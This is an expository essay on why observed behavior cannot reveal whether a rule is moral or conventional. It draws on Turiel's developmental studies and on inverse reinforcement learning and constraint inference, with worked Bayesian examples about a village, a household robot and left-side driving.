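# Why observed behavior cannot reveal whether a rule is moral or merely conventional

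## Moral rules, conventions and what a demonstration records

People follow many rules that they rarely state, and a newcomer, whether a child or a machine, learns a good part of them by watching. Psychologists divide such rules into two broad kinds. People take a moral rule to hold in other places and times as well as their own, whatever the local authorities say. A convention holds because a community or an authority has settled on it, and it could have been different. "Moral" here is the opposite of "non-moral" rather than "immoral", so calling a rule moral describes how people treat it and does not endorse it. The two kinds can lead to exactly the same conduct, which raises the question of whether the kind of rule is identifiable from conduct alone, meaning that enough observations of conduct would settle which kind it is.

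In an imagined village, nobody hits other people and nobody wears shoes indoors. An observer who stayed for a year could record both regularities, in thousands of quarrels that ended without a blow and thousands of pairs of shoes beside front doors. If someone asked the residents, they would probably say that hitting would still be wrong if the village council permitted it, and that it is wrong abroad too. They would probably also say that the council or the householder could drop the rule about shoes, and that foreigners who keep their shoes on indoors do nothing wrong. But the council never permitted hitting or indoor shoes that year, and the residents never left the village, so the observer's record cannot show how they would have judged either act in those circumstances.

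### Turiel's moral/conventional task

Developmental psychologists have asked people for such opinions since the 1970s, using an interview that Elliot Turiel designed. Turiel doubted a view he found in Jean Piaget and in his own teacher, Lawrence Kohlberg, that young children have a single idea of wrongness, roughly that of breaking adults' rules or getting punished, and separate morality from convention only later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* recounts that Turiel took his questions from moral philosophers. R. M. Hare had argued that moral judgments are universalizable, which Turiel took to mean that they apply to other people, places and times. Alan Gewirth had argued that institutional practices cannot release anyone from a moral obligation.

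The interview runs as follows.

1. The interviewer tells a short story about a transgression that the child will recognize. One child pushes another off a swing, for example, or a pupil calls the teacher by her first name.
2. The interviewer asks whether the act is wrong.
3. Next comes the authority question: would the act still be wrong if the teacher said that the school had no rule against it?
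4. The generalizability question follows: would the act be wrong at another school, in another country or at another time?
5. Finally the interviewer asks the child for a reason.

A child treats the act as a moral transgression if they call it wrong, say that permission would make no difference and extend the judgment to other places. They treat it as a breach of convention if they call it wrong but say it would be acceptable with the teacher's permission, and apply the rule only at school. The child's reasons are a further check, because Turiel expected children to cite harm, justice or rights for moral transgressions, and custom, good order, authority or likely punishment for conventional ones.

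Between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s, researchers ran this interview many times with what they took to be clear cases. Children typically judged unprovoked hitting, stealing and destroying someone's property to be wrong regardless of permission or place. They judged chewing gum in class, talking without raising a hand and calling the teacher by her first name to be wrong only when and where a rule forbade it. Most children answered differently about the two sets by their fourth birthday. Forbes, Kaufman and Killen (2024), in *Development of Moral Cognition*, put the first signs of the distinction at age three and say it grows stronger toward four. They add that children treat physical harm as a moral matter by about three, but psychological harm only at around five or six.

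The pattern also appears with real transgressions. *Social Interactions and the Development of Social Concepts in Pre-School Children* (Nucci and Turiel, 1976) reports a study in which pairs of investigators watched children aged three to five in preschools around Santa Cruz, California. When a child broke a rule, one investigator recorded the event. The other found a child who had seen it and asked, in effect, whether the act would be wrong if there were no rule. A judge who did not know the hypothesis then sorted the events from written descriptions, counting injuries, losses and broken promises as moral and messes and bad manners as conventional. The children and the judge agreed on 43 of 46 events.

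Children's answers depend on how the questions are worded. Smetana, Jambon and colleagues (2012), in *Reciprocal Associations Between Young Children's Developing Moral Judgments and Theory of Mind*, interviewed 70 American children three times over a year, starting when they were about two and a half to four. The moral items were hitting, shoving, teasing and name-calling. At the first interview, 93% of answers rejected these acts, and 81% still rejected them at home or at another school. The question labeled "authority independence", however, asked whether the act would be all right if the teacher did not see it, which tests fear of getting caught more than whether permission makes the act acceptable. Another question asked whether the act would be all right if all the teachers got together and said that kids may do it. This is closer to Turiel's authority question, and many preschoolers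 thought the teachers' agreement would make hitting or teasing acceptable. Only 69% of answers still rejected the acts at the first interview and 63% a year later, while rejections in the case where the teacher did not see rose from 80% to 92%.

Those figures cover only moral acts. Smetana, Rote and colleagues compared moral and conventional transgressions in *Developmental changes and individual differences in young children's moral judgments*, which also followed 70 American children of these ages for a year. At the first interview, the children distinguished the two kinds of transgression on every criterion except how much punishment an act deserved, where only the older children did so.

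A recent experiment had a different result. In *No Fair!*, Yucel, Brence and Vaish (2026) asked 30 four-year-olds whether an act they had called bad would be okay if their teacher said it was okay. For harmful acts such as hitting and hair-pulling, 70% of answers were still "not okay". For conventional breaches such as wearing pajamas to school, the figure was 64%, too close for the researchers to tell the two apart. The sample is small, and the same children did rate the harmful acts as worse. Their answers about harmful acts are also close to those that Smetana and Jambon's preschoolers gave about the united teachers, so the surprise is how often they rejected a teacher's permission to break a convention. The standard finding therefore describes a strong tendency across many studies, but researchers cannot count on seeing it in every small group of four-year-olds.

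### Two separate properties

Turiel's authority question tests for authority-dependence, which is whether an act would stop being wrong if the relevant authority or group permitted it. Generalizability is whether the act would also be wrong in other places, times and communities. The answers to these two questions usually go together for schoolyard examples, and the interview's scoring uses this pattern, but either answer can vary without the other.

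| | Wrong in other places and times too | Wrong only here |
|---|---|---|
| **Still wrong if the authority permits it** | Hitting someone without provocation | A disgusting breach of table manners, as American college students judge it |
| **No longer wrong if the authority permits it** | Moving a pawn backward in chess (a possible case, untested) | Calling the teacher by her first name |

The table manners example comes from experiments by the philosopher Shaun Nichols, described in *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction* (Kelly, Stich and colleagues, 2007). American college students thought that a disgusting act at the table would be wrong even with permission, but did not extend that judgment to other places. American children judged that the same etiquette rules held regardless of authority and applied in other places too, which would move the rules one cell to the left.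 An act's place in the table can therefore depend on who is judging it. Religious rules are a second example for the upper right cell. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, orthodox Jewish children judged that breaking various rules of their religion would be wrong even if an authority permitted it, but did not apply those rules to everyone. Exceptions like these contribute to a wider dispute over whether people's judgments fall into two kinds.

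The lower left cell is the hardest to fill from experiments, but chess offers a candidate. *Young children enforce social norms* uses the example of moving a pawn backward to illustrate a special sort of rule, one where a person who breaks it is simply not playing chess. The rule holds everywhere people play chess, yet players could agree to change it, and then the move would be fine. Because the rule applies only where people play the game, a strict reader might deny that it is general at all.

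Neither property makes a rule free of exceptions. In *Capturing the Complexity of Moral Development and Education*, Nucci and Turiel report that virtually all the children and adolescents they interviewed, aged about 7 to 17, opposed hitting without provocation. But at least half at each age said one would have a right to hit back if the other child had struck first. The moral rule these children hold is narrower than "never hit", and an observer in a village where nobody strikes first would have no chance to learn this.

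### Conventions as solutions to coordination problems

A rule can be arbitrary and also very stable. The philosopher David Lewis gave the classic explanation in *Convention* (1969). He treated a convention as one of several workable solutions to a coordination problem, in which each person's best action depends on what the others do and everyone gains if their actions fit together.

Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road. If both keep to their own left or both keep to their own right, they pass safely and each gets a payoff of 1. If one keeps left and the other right, they block the road and each gets 0. Both matching arrangements are stable, because a driver who switches alone drops from 1 to 0. The payoffs don't favor either side. But once people expect one another to keep left, each has a reason to do so, and each driver who keeps left confirms the expectation. These drivers prefer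 to keep left only if others do, and would be just as happy to keep right if others did.

Shaking hands with the right hand is another convention, which *Cultural evolution from the producers' standpoint* cites in connection with Lewis. Conventions can arise without a decree. In *Experimental emergence of conventions in human dyads*, pairs of people facing an unfamiliar coordination problem arrived at simple conventions even when they could not communicate. An authority can also impose a convention, as when a government decides which side of the road drivers use.

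Lewis's conventions and Turiel's do not match exactly. Turiel drew more on the philosopher John Searle, and he and his collaborators have made almost no use of the literature that followed Lewis's book. Turiel's authority question assumes that someone has the power to change the rule, whereas no single person has the power to change how people shake hands. The rule about shoes fits Lewis's account only loosely, since a householder may want clean floors whatever the neighbors do. But doormats or cloth overshoes would also keep floors clean, and a visitor needs to know which solution this village has adopted. In both accounts, the community has settled on one option where others would have worked, and this is the feature that matters to an observer.

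### What a demonstration contains and what learners make of it

In machine learning, a demonstration is a record of situations and the actions people took in them, without their reasons. Written out, it is a sequence

τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, s_T)

in which s_t is the state at step t and a_t is the action that the person takes there. The state might include where the person is standing, what she has on her feet and who else is in the room. A visit to a house in the village would begin with a state (outside, shoes on), then an action (remove shoes), a new state (outside, shoes off), another action (walk in) and so on. The sequence has no entry for why the visitor took off her shoes, and none for what she would have done under another rule.

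A learner can simply copy behavior by fitting a mapping from states to actions. Two other families of methods first try to explain the behavior. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward, a number that scores each action in each state, and searches for behavior that maximizes the total. Inverse reinforcement learning, one of the two families, instead starts from demonstrations and a description of the environment: the possible states, the available actions and where each action leads. It infers a reward that would explain the behavior, meaning that someone pursuing that reward would act roughly as the demonstrators did. After enough visits to the village, the inferred reward might include a large penalty for walking indoors in shoes.

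Constraint inference looks for prohibitions instead. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, set out the usual form of the problem. Leaving aside a term that allows for some randomness in behavior, the demonstrator chooses actions so as to

maximize E[Σ γᵗ r(s_t, a_t)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ c(s_t, a_t)] ≤ ε.

Here r is the reward, c is a cost that marks forbidden conduct, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later steps less weight. E is an average over possible outcomes, and ε is the most cost the demonstrator may incur. If costs are never negative and ε is zero, the prohibition is absolute. The learner typically estimates c from the environment, the demonstrations and the reward.

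Liu and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a small grid in which an expert takes a detour from a start square to a goal. The learner is given the goal and begins with no constraints, so it plans the direct route. The expert avoided an area that this route crosses, so the learner marks that area as off limits and plans again. It repeats this process until its planned route matches the demonstration.

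The same reasoning applies to the village. Taking off shoes delays a visitor who wants to reach the kitchen, and a child who wants a toy could sometimes get it faster by hitting whoever holds it. Since the villagers accept the delay and forgo the toy, the learner concludes that entering with shoes on and hitting are both forbidden. Its output represents each prohibition as a large penalty for an action in a state.

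Liu and colleagues point out that different combinations of reward and constraint can explain the same demonstrations. Someone may walk around a lawn because she dislikes wet grass or because the owner forbids crossing it. Constraint inference methods commonly assume that the reward is known and attribute any detour it does not explain to a prohibition. This assumption lets the learner separate prohibitions from tastes, but it does not help determine whether a prohibition is moral or conventional.

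### What people do and what they think they ought to do

A regularity can also be a mere habit. Nucci and Turiel quote the sociologist Max Weber's example of people who customarily eat a certain kind of breakfast every morning but have no obligation to do so. Weber called such a practice a custom, and reserved "convention" for customs that a group regards as binding and enforces through disapproval. A learner that recorded only what people ate could easily mistake the habit for an obligation.

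Disapproval helps an observer avoid that mistake. If a visitor eats an unusual breakfast and nobody minds, the porridge was probably a habit. If he walks in with muddy boots and his hosts protest, he has broken a rule that they think people ought to follow. But their protest does not tell him whether the rule is moral or conventional. Weber observed that ethical norms, too, owe much of their hold to the likelihood of disapproval. The strength of the disapproval is also a poor guide. When Nucci and Turiel rated the intensity of adults' responses in the Santa Cruz preschools, the average was 1.42 for moral transgressions and 1.45 for conventional ones. One teacher, furious with a boy for drawing on things with a crayon, ordered him to stay after school and scrub the marks off with Ajax. The content of the responses did differ, since victims complained of harm. But if nobody in a village breaks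 either rule, a record of their behavior contains no responses.

Children face a version of this difficulty even when an adult states the rule aloud. *Young children conform more to norms than to preferences* describes a child whose mother wants her to clean her room. The child knows she is expected to do it, but she may not know whether cleanliness is a general expectation or only her mother's preference. Without knowing that, she cannot tell whether the rule will still apply at her grandmother's house.

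## Why both kinds of rule fit the same behavior

Suppose the observer in the village has already worked out that residents treat hitting people and wearing shoes indoors as forbidden. Whether each rule is moral or conventional depends partly on what residents would do if the council or the householder dropped it. A short calculation shows why watching for a year doesn't help the observer tell which kind of rule each one is.

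### Two hypotheses about one prohibition

For each act open to a person, let f = 1 if the act breaks the rule and f = 0 if it does not. For each context, let g = 1 if the rule has backing, meaning that local authority or practice supports it, and g = 0 if it has none. The two hypotheses assign these costs to an act:

moral: cost = λf

conventional: cost = λgf

The positive number λ measures how strongly people avoid breaking the rule. Under the moral hypothesis, a violation carries a penalty of λ everywhere. Under the conventional hypothesis, it carries that penalty only where the rule has backing.

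People have lapses, so the learner needs a model of choice that allows for them. A standard model makes the probability of an act proportional to exp(reward − cost):

P(a | s) = exp(r(s, a) − cost(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(r(s, b) − cost(s, b))

The sum runs over every act b available in situation s. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) uses an exponential model of this kind to infer constraints, but gives probability zero to any path that breaks one, which corresponds to letting λ grow without limit.

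Constraint inference treats a prohibition as a separate limit, but writing it as a cost instead makes little difference to the argument. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) proved in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, under mild conditions, someone who maximizes reward within a limit on cost acts exactly like someone with no limit who subtracts a suitable multiple of that cost from the reward. In the village, λ is that multiple.

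Now let the observer record n choices, a₁ to a_n, in situations s₁ to s_n. If each choice depends only on its own situation, the likelihood of the whole record D under either hypothesis is the product of the n separate probabilities. If g = 1 in every situation, then λgf = λf for every available act. The top line of the formula is the same under both hypotheses, and so is every term in the sum below it. Each of the n probabilities therefore matches, and

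P(D | moral) = P(D | conventional).

Bayes' rule gives the odds after seeing the data as the odds beforehand multiplied by the ratio of the likelihoods:

P(moral | D) / P(conventional | D) = [P(moral) / P(conventional)] × [P(D | moral) / P(D | conventional)]

The last ratio is 1 for every n, so an observer who started at even odds will still be at even odds after any number of demonstrations.

### A worked example

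Suppose breaking the rule is worth 1 to a resident, perhaps because her hands are full and she wants to walk straight in. Complying is worth 0, and λ = 4. Where the rule has backing, a violation has a net value of 1 − 4 = −3 under both hypotheses, so its probability is e⁻³ / (1 + e⁻³) = 0.0498 / 1.0498, or 0.047. Without backing, the probability is still 0.047 under the moral hypothesis, but under the conventional hypothesis λ is no longer subtracted, so the probability rises to e / (1 + e) = 2.718 / 3.718, or 0.731.

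| Probability of a violation | Rule has backing (g = 1) | Rule has no backing (g = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| **Moral** | 0.047 | 0.047 |
| **Conventional** | 0.047 | 0.731 |
| **An equal mixture** | 0.047 | 0.269 |

In 1,000 entrances with the rule in force, both hypotheses predict about 47 pairs of shoes on the floorboards. If the village dropped the rule, the moral hypothesis would still predict about 47, while the conventional one would predict about 731. The observer has only recorded entrances with the rule in force, so the record fits both hypotheses equally well.

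The last row covers rules that depend partly on authority. A householder might still mind shoes a little even if the whole village gave up the rule. The cost of a violation is therefore α + βg, where α is the part that holds regardless and β is the part that needs backing. The moral hypothesis sets α = 4 and β = 0, the conventional one sets α = 0 and β = 4, and the mixture sets both to 2. When the rule has backing (g = 1), only the sum α + β affects behavior. The record can show that the sum is 4, but every split of the 4 fits equally well, and the predictions for a place without backing range from 0.047 to 0.731.

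### A shortage of data and a gap in its structure

More observations make some estimates more precise. The standard error of the violation frequency is about 0.021 for 100 entrances and about 0.0002 for a million. That is precise enough to distinguish λ = 4 from λ = 2, which would make residents break the rule 27% of the time even with backing. But a million entrances provide no more information than a hundred about how the cost splits into α and β.

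*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) describes this difference in terms of curvature, which measures how sensitive the best behavior is to a change in the reward. A few demonstrations are enough to estimate the reward in a direction where the curvature is large, but no number is enough where it is zero. In the village, raising α by 1 and lowering β by 1 changes nobody's behavior, so the curvature in that direction is zero. The information about α and β is a sum of two-by-two matrices, one for each observed entrance, whose entries all equal p(1 − p), where p = 0.047. This sum is zero in the direction (1, −1), however many entrances are observed.

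Richer feedback from the same place has the same limitation. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied four kinds of feedback: demonstrations, comparisons between two paths, corrections and emergency stops. With unlimited data, comparisons narrowed the set of possible rewards the most. But Larian and colleagues showed that even unlimited feedback from a single environment leaves some ambiguity, which they call "structural rather than data-driven". Asking residents to rank two visits, one with shoes on and one with shoes off, would not distinguish the two hypotheses if both visits took place under the village's rule, because both hypotheses predict the same ranking by the same margin.

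Another year in the village would therefore give the observer more data but would not close this gap. To close it, the observer needs to see the choices people make where g = 0.

### The conditions behind "cannot"

Behavior fails to reveal the kind of rule only when the rule's backing is always present. If the backing were always absent, the two hypotheses would predict 0.047 and 0.731 from the outset, and a modest record of behavior would be enough to tell them apart.

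"Always present" has to cover the options people turned down as well as those they took. Suppose a resident can entertain friends at home or at an inn across the border, where nobody has a rule about shoes. The inn is more attractive to her if she regards the rule as a convention than if she regards it as moral, because a convention would not apply there and she could keep her shoes on. Her decision to stay at home is therefore weak evidence for the moral hypothesis, even though the observer never sees her anywhere without the rule. When people plan several steps ahead, the two hypotheses are certain to give their behavior the same likelihood only if the rule has backing in every context they could reach.

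The calculation also uses the same λ, rewards and model of choice for both hypotheses, and it treats the data as demonstrations only, which show what the residents do but not why. The proof does not apply to an observer who has other information from talking to the residents, reading the council's regulations or knowing that blows hurt. There may also still be an answer to whether the rule is moral or conventional, because the residents may hold definite opinions about it that don't show in their behavior.

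### Adding punishment to the record

Residents will sometimes break a rule, and the observer could record whether others punish them. Let q be the probability that a violation is punished. Each punished violation multiplies the likelihood of the record by q, and each unpunished one multiplies it by 1 − q. If residents punish 38 of 47 violations, for example, the extra factor is q³⁸(1 − q)⁹. If they are equally likely to punish breaches of moral rules and conventions, q is the same under both hypotheses, and the factor cancels from the likelihood ratio.

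The prospect of punishment may also deter people. If a punished offender loses k, the expected loss from a violation rises from λ to λ + qk. This increase occurs under both hypotheses, so the predicted frequencies of violation still match.

Punishment would help an observer tell moral rules from conventional ones if its frequency differed between them. Suppose residents punish 90% of moral violations and 60% of conventional ones. Each punishment then multiplies the odds that the rule is moral by 1.5, and each unpunished violation divides them by 4. But the observer must know the two percentages in advance, and they have to come from rules already classified by other means. The percentages may also be close together. In the Santa Cruz preschools, adults responded to moral and conventional transgressions with almost the same average intensity, and some communities enforce rules that protect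 nobody.

### Earlier results on ambiguous rewards

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described a related problem in one of the first papers on inverse reinforcement learning, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They characterized all the rewards under which a given pattern of behavior is optimal, and called the size of this set "degeneracy". An extreme example is a reward that is the same for every act in every state, which makes all behavior equally good. To choose among the candidates, Ng and Russell suggested heuristics that favor rewards under which the observed behavior is most clearly better than the alternatives.

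The exponential model already rules out the constant reward, under which residents would wear their shoes indoors half the time. But neither the model nor a preference for wide margins helps distinguish a moral rule from a convention, because where the rule has backing, the reward for complying is 3 higher than the reward for violating under both hypotheses.

A closer relative is a theorem by Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They asked which changes to a reward would leave a given type of data exactly as it was, even with infinitely many observations. For paths that people generate by exponential choice in a fixed environment, they found three kinds of change, which can also occur together:

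- **Potential shaping.** Give every state s a number Φ(s), and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount on later rewards. The additions cancel along a path, so they do not affect which path is best.
- **Redistribution among outcomes.** If an action can have several results, shift reward from one result to another while keeping the action's average reward the same.
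- **Changes out of reach.** Alter the reward in any way for steps that nobody can reach from where the demonstrations start.

The moral and conventional hypotheses disagree only about violations in contexts without backing. If the demonstrators cannot reach such contexts, the two hypotheses differ only in rewards that cannot affect the demonstrators' behavior, so the village calculation is a simple case of the theorem. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the general result to environments with continuous states and actions, where the data are still unaltered by potential shaping and by reward changes in places the demonstrators have no chance of reaching.

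Skalse and colleagues add that ambiguity is harmless if all the remaining candidates lead to the same result in the task. A machine that will work only in the village, with the council's rules in force, will behave equally well whether it treats wearing shoes indoors as immoral or merely unconventional. They note that if the machine moves to a place whose reachable states are very different, what it has learned depends mostly on its inductive bias, the built-in tendency of an algorithm to favor some explanations over others.

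They also prove that combining two sources of data reduces ambiguity if each source excludes some rewards that the other allows. Records of punishment may well reduce the ambiguity left by demonstrations, since punishment helps to separate a binding rule from a habit such as eating porridge for breakfast. But this need not help distinguish moral rules from conventions, and it won't if people punish violations of both in the same way.

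In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) measure how much loss the remaining ambiguity could cause. They say most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward from the feasible set, which is the set of rewards that fit the data, and treat it as the true one. They propose choosing the course of action whose worst loss across the set is smallest.

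In the village example, suppose a learner is in a place without backing. If the rule is moral, breaking it yields 1 − 4 = −3 instead of 0, a loss of 3. If the rule is a convention, complying gives up a benefit of 1. A learner that has to choose outright should therefore comply, and risk losing 1 rather than 3. Inside the village, complying risks nothing because it is best under both hypotheses.

This principle guides action under ambiguity but does not reduce the ambiguity. Its recommendation also depends on the stakes. If breaking the rule were worth 3 instead of 1, complying would risk a loss of 3 and violating would risk a loss of only 1, so a learner following the same principle would break the rule.

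### Results about constraints

A similar ambiguity arises in constraint inference. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) consider a driver crossing a forest without hitting a tree. The true constraint forbids states in which the car has hit a tree. A larger set, which control engineers call a backward reachable tube, also includes every state from which a collision is inevitable, such as heading for a trunk too fast to turn away.

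A driver who avoids only the collisions and a driver who avoids the larger set behave identically, because anyone who enters the larger set ends up in a tree. Qadri and colleagues proved that the problem of avoiding collisions and the problem of avoiding the larger set have the same solutions, so we cannot tell from safe demonstrations which constraint the driver is following. They also proved that an idealized constraint learner recovers the larger set. In simulations with about 200 pairs of starting points and goals around a circular obstacle, the learned region roughly matched this set. It nearly matched the obstacle for an agile car and was noticeably larger for a sluggish one. A constraint inferred from the sluggish car can therefore make an agile car too cautious.

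In both the forest and the village, two prohibitions require the same conduct in one setting and different conduct in another. The cases that would distinguish them are missing from the record for different reasons. In the forest, no driver can pass through the larger set and stay safe, so watching the same car for longer will never produce such a case. In the village, the council could permit indoor shoes tomorrow, which could produce one.

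In *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) propose a way to learn constraints from safe demonstrations alone. They first fit a model of how the system moves, then use it to generate paths near the demonstrated ones that would have earned more reward. These higher-reward paths count as evidence of a prohibition because the expert passed them up, just as the villagers passed up the quicker option of entering with their shoes on.

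These imagined alternatives change the act but keep the backing fixed. To tell a moral rule from a convention, the learner would need to see how people behave when the act stays the same and the backing changes, and the record has no such cases. Adding backing to the description of the state would not supply them. Liu and colleagues give the example of the gap drivers keep when merging onto a highway, which depends on speed, traffic and weather. A learner could infer the effect of weather from records that include storms, but not from a year of sunshine, even if every entry had a field for rain.

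### Demonstrators who may be irrational

These arguments all assume that the learner knows how people's wants lead to their actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is the reward and p is a "planner" that turns rewards into behavior and includes the person's biases and mistakes. The learner sees only the behavior, p(R). For any behavior and any reward, some planner produces that behavior from that reward.

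A resident who never hits anyone could dislike hitting and plan competently. He could also love hitting but always do the opposite of what he wants. Or his planning might produce the same peaceful behavior whatever he wanted.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that a preference for simple explanations does not rule out the second and third stories, strange as they seem. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward. Reversing both takes only a short instruction, so the perverse resident is about as simple as the sensible one. The resident whose wants make no difference is among the simplest, since describing him requires little beyond the behavior itself. They argue, without a formal proof, that a realistic account of human wants and biases is much longer. They conclude that learners need "normative assumptions" about which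 rewards are likely and what counts as a mistake, and that observation alone cannot supply these.

This problem is in one respect worse than the one in the village because, as Armstrong and Mindermann point out, watching an irrational person in more environments need not resolve it. If the observer knows the model of choice, enough choices from a context where g = 0 would separate the moral and conventional hypotheses. An observer who also doubts the model of choice faces both problems at once. A villager who takes off her shoes abroad may believe that the rule applies there, or she may be acting from habit.

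### Good priors and simple rules

A critic could reply that no practical learner relies on likelihoods alone. Every method also favors some explanations over others, and a good preference can pick out the right one when several fit the data equally well. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports an example from a grid world, using a method that assumed the reward combined a small number of underlying features. The method recovered the true features and then performed near-optimally in two altered versions of the grid. The assumption was correct because the researchers had built the true reward from two such features.

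In the village, an observer cannot discover that a prior is wrong. Suppose one learner begins with odds of 9 to 1 that the rule about shoes is moral, and another with odds of 9 to 1 that it is a convention. After a million demonstrations with backing, both still hold their original odds, although evidence normally brings such learners closer to agreement. Both expect 4.7% of residents to break the rule while it is in force. If the village dropped the rule, the first learner would predict violations 11.6% of the time and the second 66.3%.

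A prior can still be well founded. If interviews in other villages showed that seven in ten rules of this sort were conventions, odds of 7 to 3 in favor of convention would be sensible. A learner who always guessed "convention" would then be right about 70% of the time in similar villages, but this success would come from the interviews rather than from the observed behavior.

Another kind of prior can make the behavior informative by linking the kind of rule to its strength. If moral rules typically had λ = 4 and conventions λ = 2, then 47 violations in 1,000 entrances would strongly favor a moral rule, since the observer would expect about 269 violations of a convention. But a rule's strength often doesn't indicate its kind. For example, drivers almost never choose the wrong side of the road, even though convention determines which side is wrong.

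Constraint inference methods commonly prefer simple rules. Since different sets of constraints may explain the same demonstrations, these methods look for the smallest set that makes the demonstrations most likely, as *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) explains. Anwar and colleagues, for example, start by treating all sets of constraints as equally probable, then add a penalty that favors the fewest constraints.

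It is unclear which hypothesis is simpler. The convention is simpler if we count forbidden acts, because it forbids them only where the rule has backing, but the moral rule has the shorter description, λf rather than λgf. The penalty that Anwar and colleagues use may not favor either hypothesis. They sum it over demonstrated and simulated paths, so if backing is present in all of these, both hypotheses receive the same penalty.

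The choice of what to include in the description of a state can also determine, unnoticed, whether a rule looks moral or conventional. Anwar and colleagues build on an earlier algorithm that starts with no constraints and repeatedly forbids whichever act, in whichever state, most raises the probability of the demonstrations. Suppose each state records whether there is backing. The algorithm will never forbid hitting in a state without backing, because nobody had the chance to hit anyone in such a state, so forbidding it there would not make the demonstrations more probable. The resulting rule against hitting is therefore merely conventional. If the states don't record backing, the same algorithm forbids both hitting and wearing shoes indoors, whether or not there is backing.

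Description length has a similar weakness. Armstrong and Mindermann note that an explanation's complexity depends on the programming language, and that the difference between two languages, though constant, can be large. Enough evidence ordinarily outweighs this constant, but when two explanations predict the behavior equally well, the constant determines which one is favored.

Suppose that including g adds three bits to the description, and that the prior halves the probability for each extra bit. The odds are then 8 to 1 that the rule against hitting is moral, and also 8 to 1 that the rule against indoor shoes is moral, because the competing formulas are the same for both rules. An observer who prefers short formulas will therefore put both rules in the same class. A prior that separated them would have to depend on the effects of the acts, such as the injury a blow causes.

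## What goes wrong when a learned rule is carried to a new setting

Suppose a household robot learns from the same record as the observer in the village, then moves with its owner to a city where nobody has a rule about shoes. The robot has learned not to hit people and not to wear shoes indoors, but it has no evidence about which prohibition depends on local backing. This gap did not affect how it acted in the village. Now it has to use rules learned in one context to act in another, which researchers call transfer.

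A robot in a new setting can keep a convention that no longer holds, for example by stopping every guest at the door until they take off their shoes. It can also drop a prohibition that still holds, for example by shoving a guest who is blocking the hallway. If it keeps every rule, it will never shove anyone but will annoy many guests. If it treats every rule as local, it won't impose old conventions on guests but may shove them.

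A rule can stop applying over time as well as across borders. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* discusses robots that learn norms from texts such as children's stories. Stories from ten or twenty years ago may reflect parenting norms that have since gone out of fashion, and a robot that is slow to discard those norms may help perpetuate them.

### When to drop a rule

The two errors rarely cost the same, and a simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let p be the probability that the rule is moral, H the cost of wrongly dropping it and c the cost of needlessly keeping it. Suppose also that the robot knows the rule has no backing in the new place. If it keeps the rule, it pays c whenever the rule was only a convention, so the expected cost is (1 − p)c. If it drops the rule, the expected cost is pH. Dropping is better only if pH < (1 − p)c, which rearranges to

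p < c / (H + c).

For hitting, let H = 100 and c = 1. The threshold is 1/101, or about 0.0099, so the robot should drop the rule only if it is more than 99% sure that the rule is a convention. At even odds, the expected loss is 0.5 from keeping the rule and 50 from dropping it. Even if the robot knew that seven in ten such rules were conventions, it should still keep this one, because the expected loss would be 0.7 from keeping it and 30 from dropping it. More footage from the village would not change p, so the decision would stay the same.

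In the earlier shoe example, the loss is 3 for wrongly breaking the rule and 1 for complying needlessly, so the threshold is 0.25. The two learners described earlier began with odds of 9 to 1 in opposite directions. The learner whose odds favor a moral rule will keep following the rule in the city, and the other will drop it.

Lazzati and Metelli recommend minimizing the worst possible loss, a policy that compares H with c and ignores p. It gives the same result as the threshold when p is 1/2. When a rule is very probably a convention, the policy can lead a robot to keep the rule even though dropping it has a lower expected loss.

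H and c also have to cover the same period. If the robot stops guests 500 times in a year, c is 500 rather than 1. If wrongly dropping the rule would bring a protest the first time, and the robot would then correct itself, H covers only one mistake. With H = 100, the threshold rises to 500/600, or 0.83. But a robot that keeps a needless rule may never find out, because guests who comply by taking off their shoes give no sign that anything is wrong. This is a reason to test low-stakes rules now and then, but not the rule against hitting.

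### A rule that is dangerous to keep

"When in doubt, comply" is good advice for the rules above because following them has little downside. The same policy would be dangerous in a self-driving car that learned to keep left in Britain and is now in France, where keeping left means driving into oncoming traffic.

| Rule carried to a new place | H | c | Drop it if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't hit people | 100 | 1 | 0.0099 |
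| Don't wear shoes indoors | 3 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Keep left | 100 | 100 | 0.5 |

The last row is based on the generous assumption that wrongly giving up "keep left" would be as bad as a head-on collision. Even so, the threshold is fifty times higher than for hitting. Minimizing the worst loss gives no guidance here because the two losses are equal.

Dropping the rule is also not always enough. A robot can let guests do as they like about shoes, but a car will still crash if it has no rule about which side of the road to drive on. When it enters a country that drives on the other side, it has to adopt the opposite rule. It would also have to switch if its own country changed sides, as Sweden did in 1967.

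A more abstract rule, "keep to the side that other drivers use," would have worked in both countries. But British footage fits this rule and "keep left" equally well, since the other drivers in it are all on the left. The footage is therefore ambiguous in the same way as the behavior the observer saw in the village, and here neither interpretation is the cautious one.

Following an ordinary convention can also do more harm in an emergency. A robot that makes a paramedic stop and take off her boots delays her by enforcing a rule that causes almost no inconvenience on other days.

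### Experiments on transferring constraints

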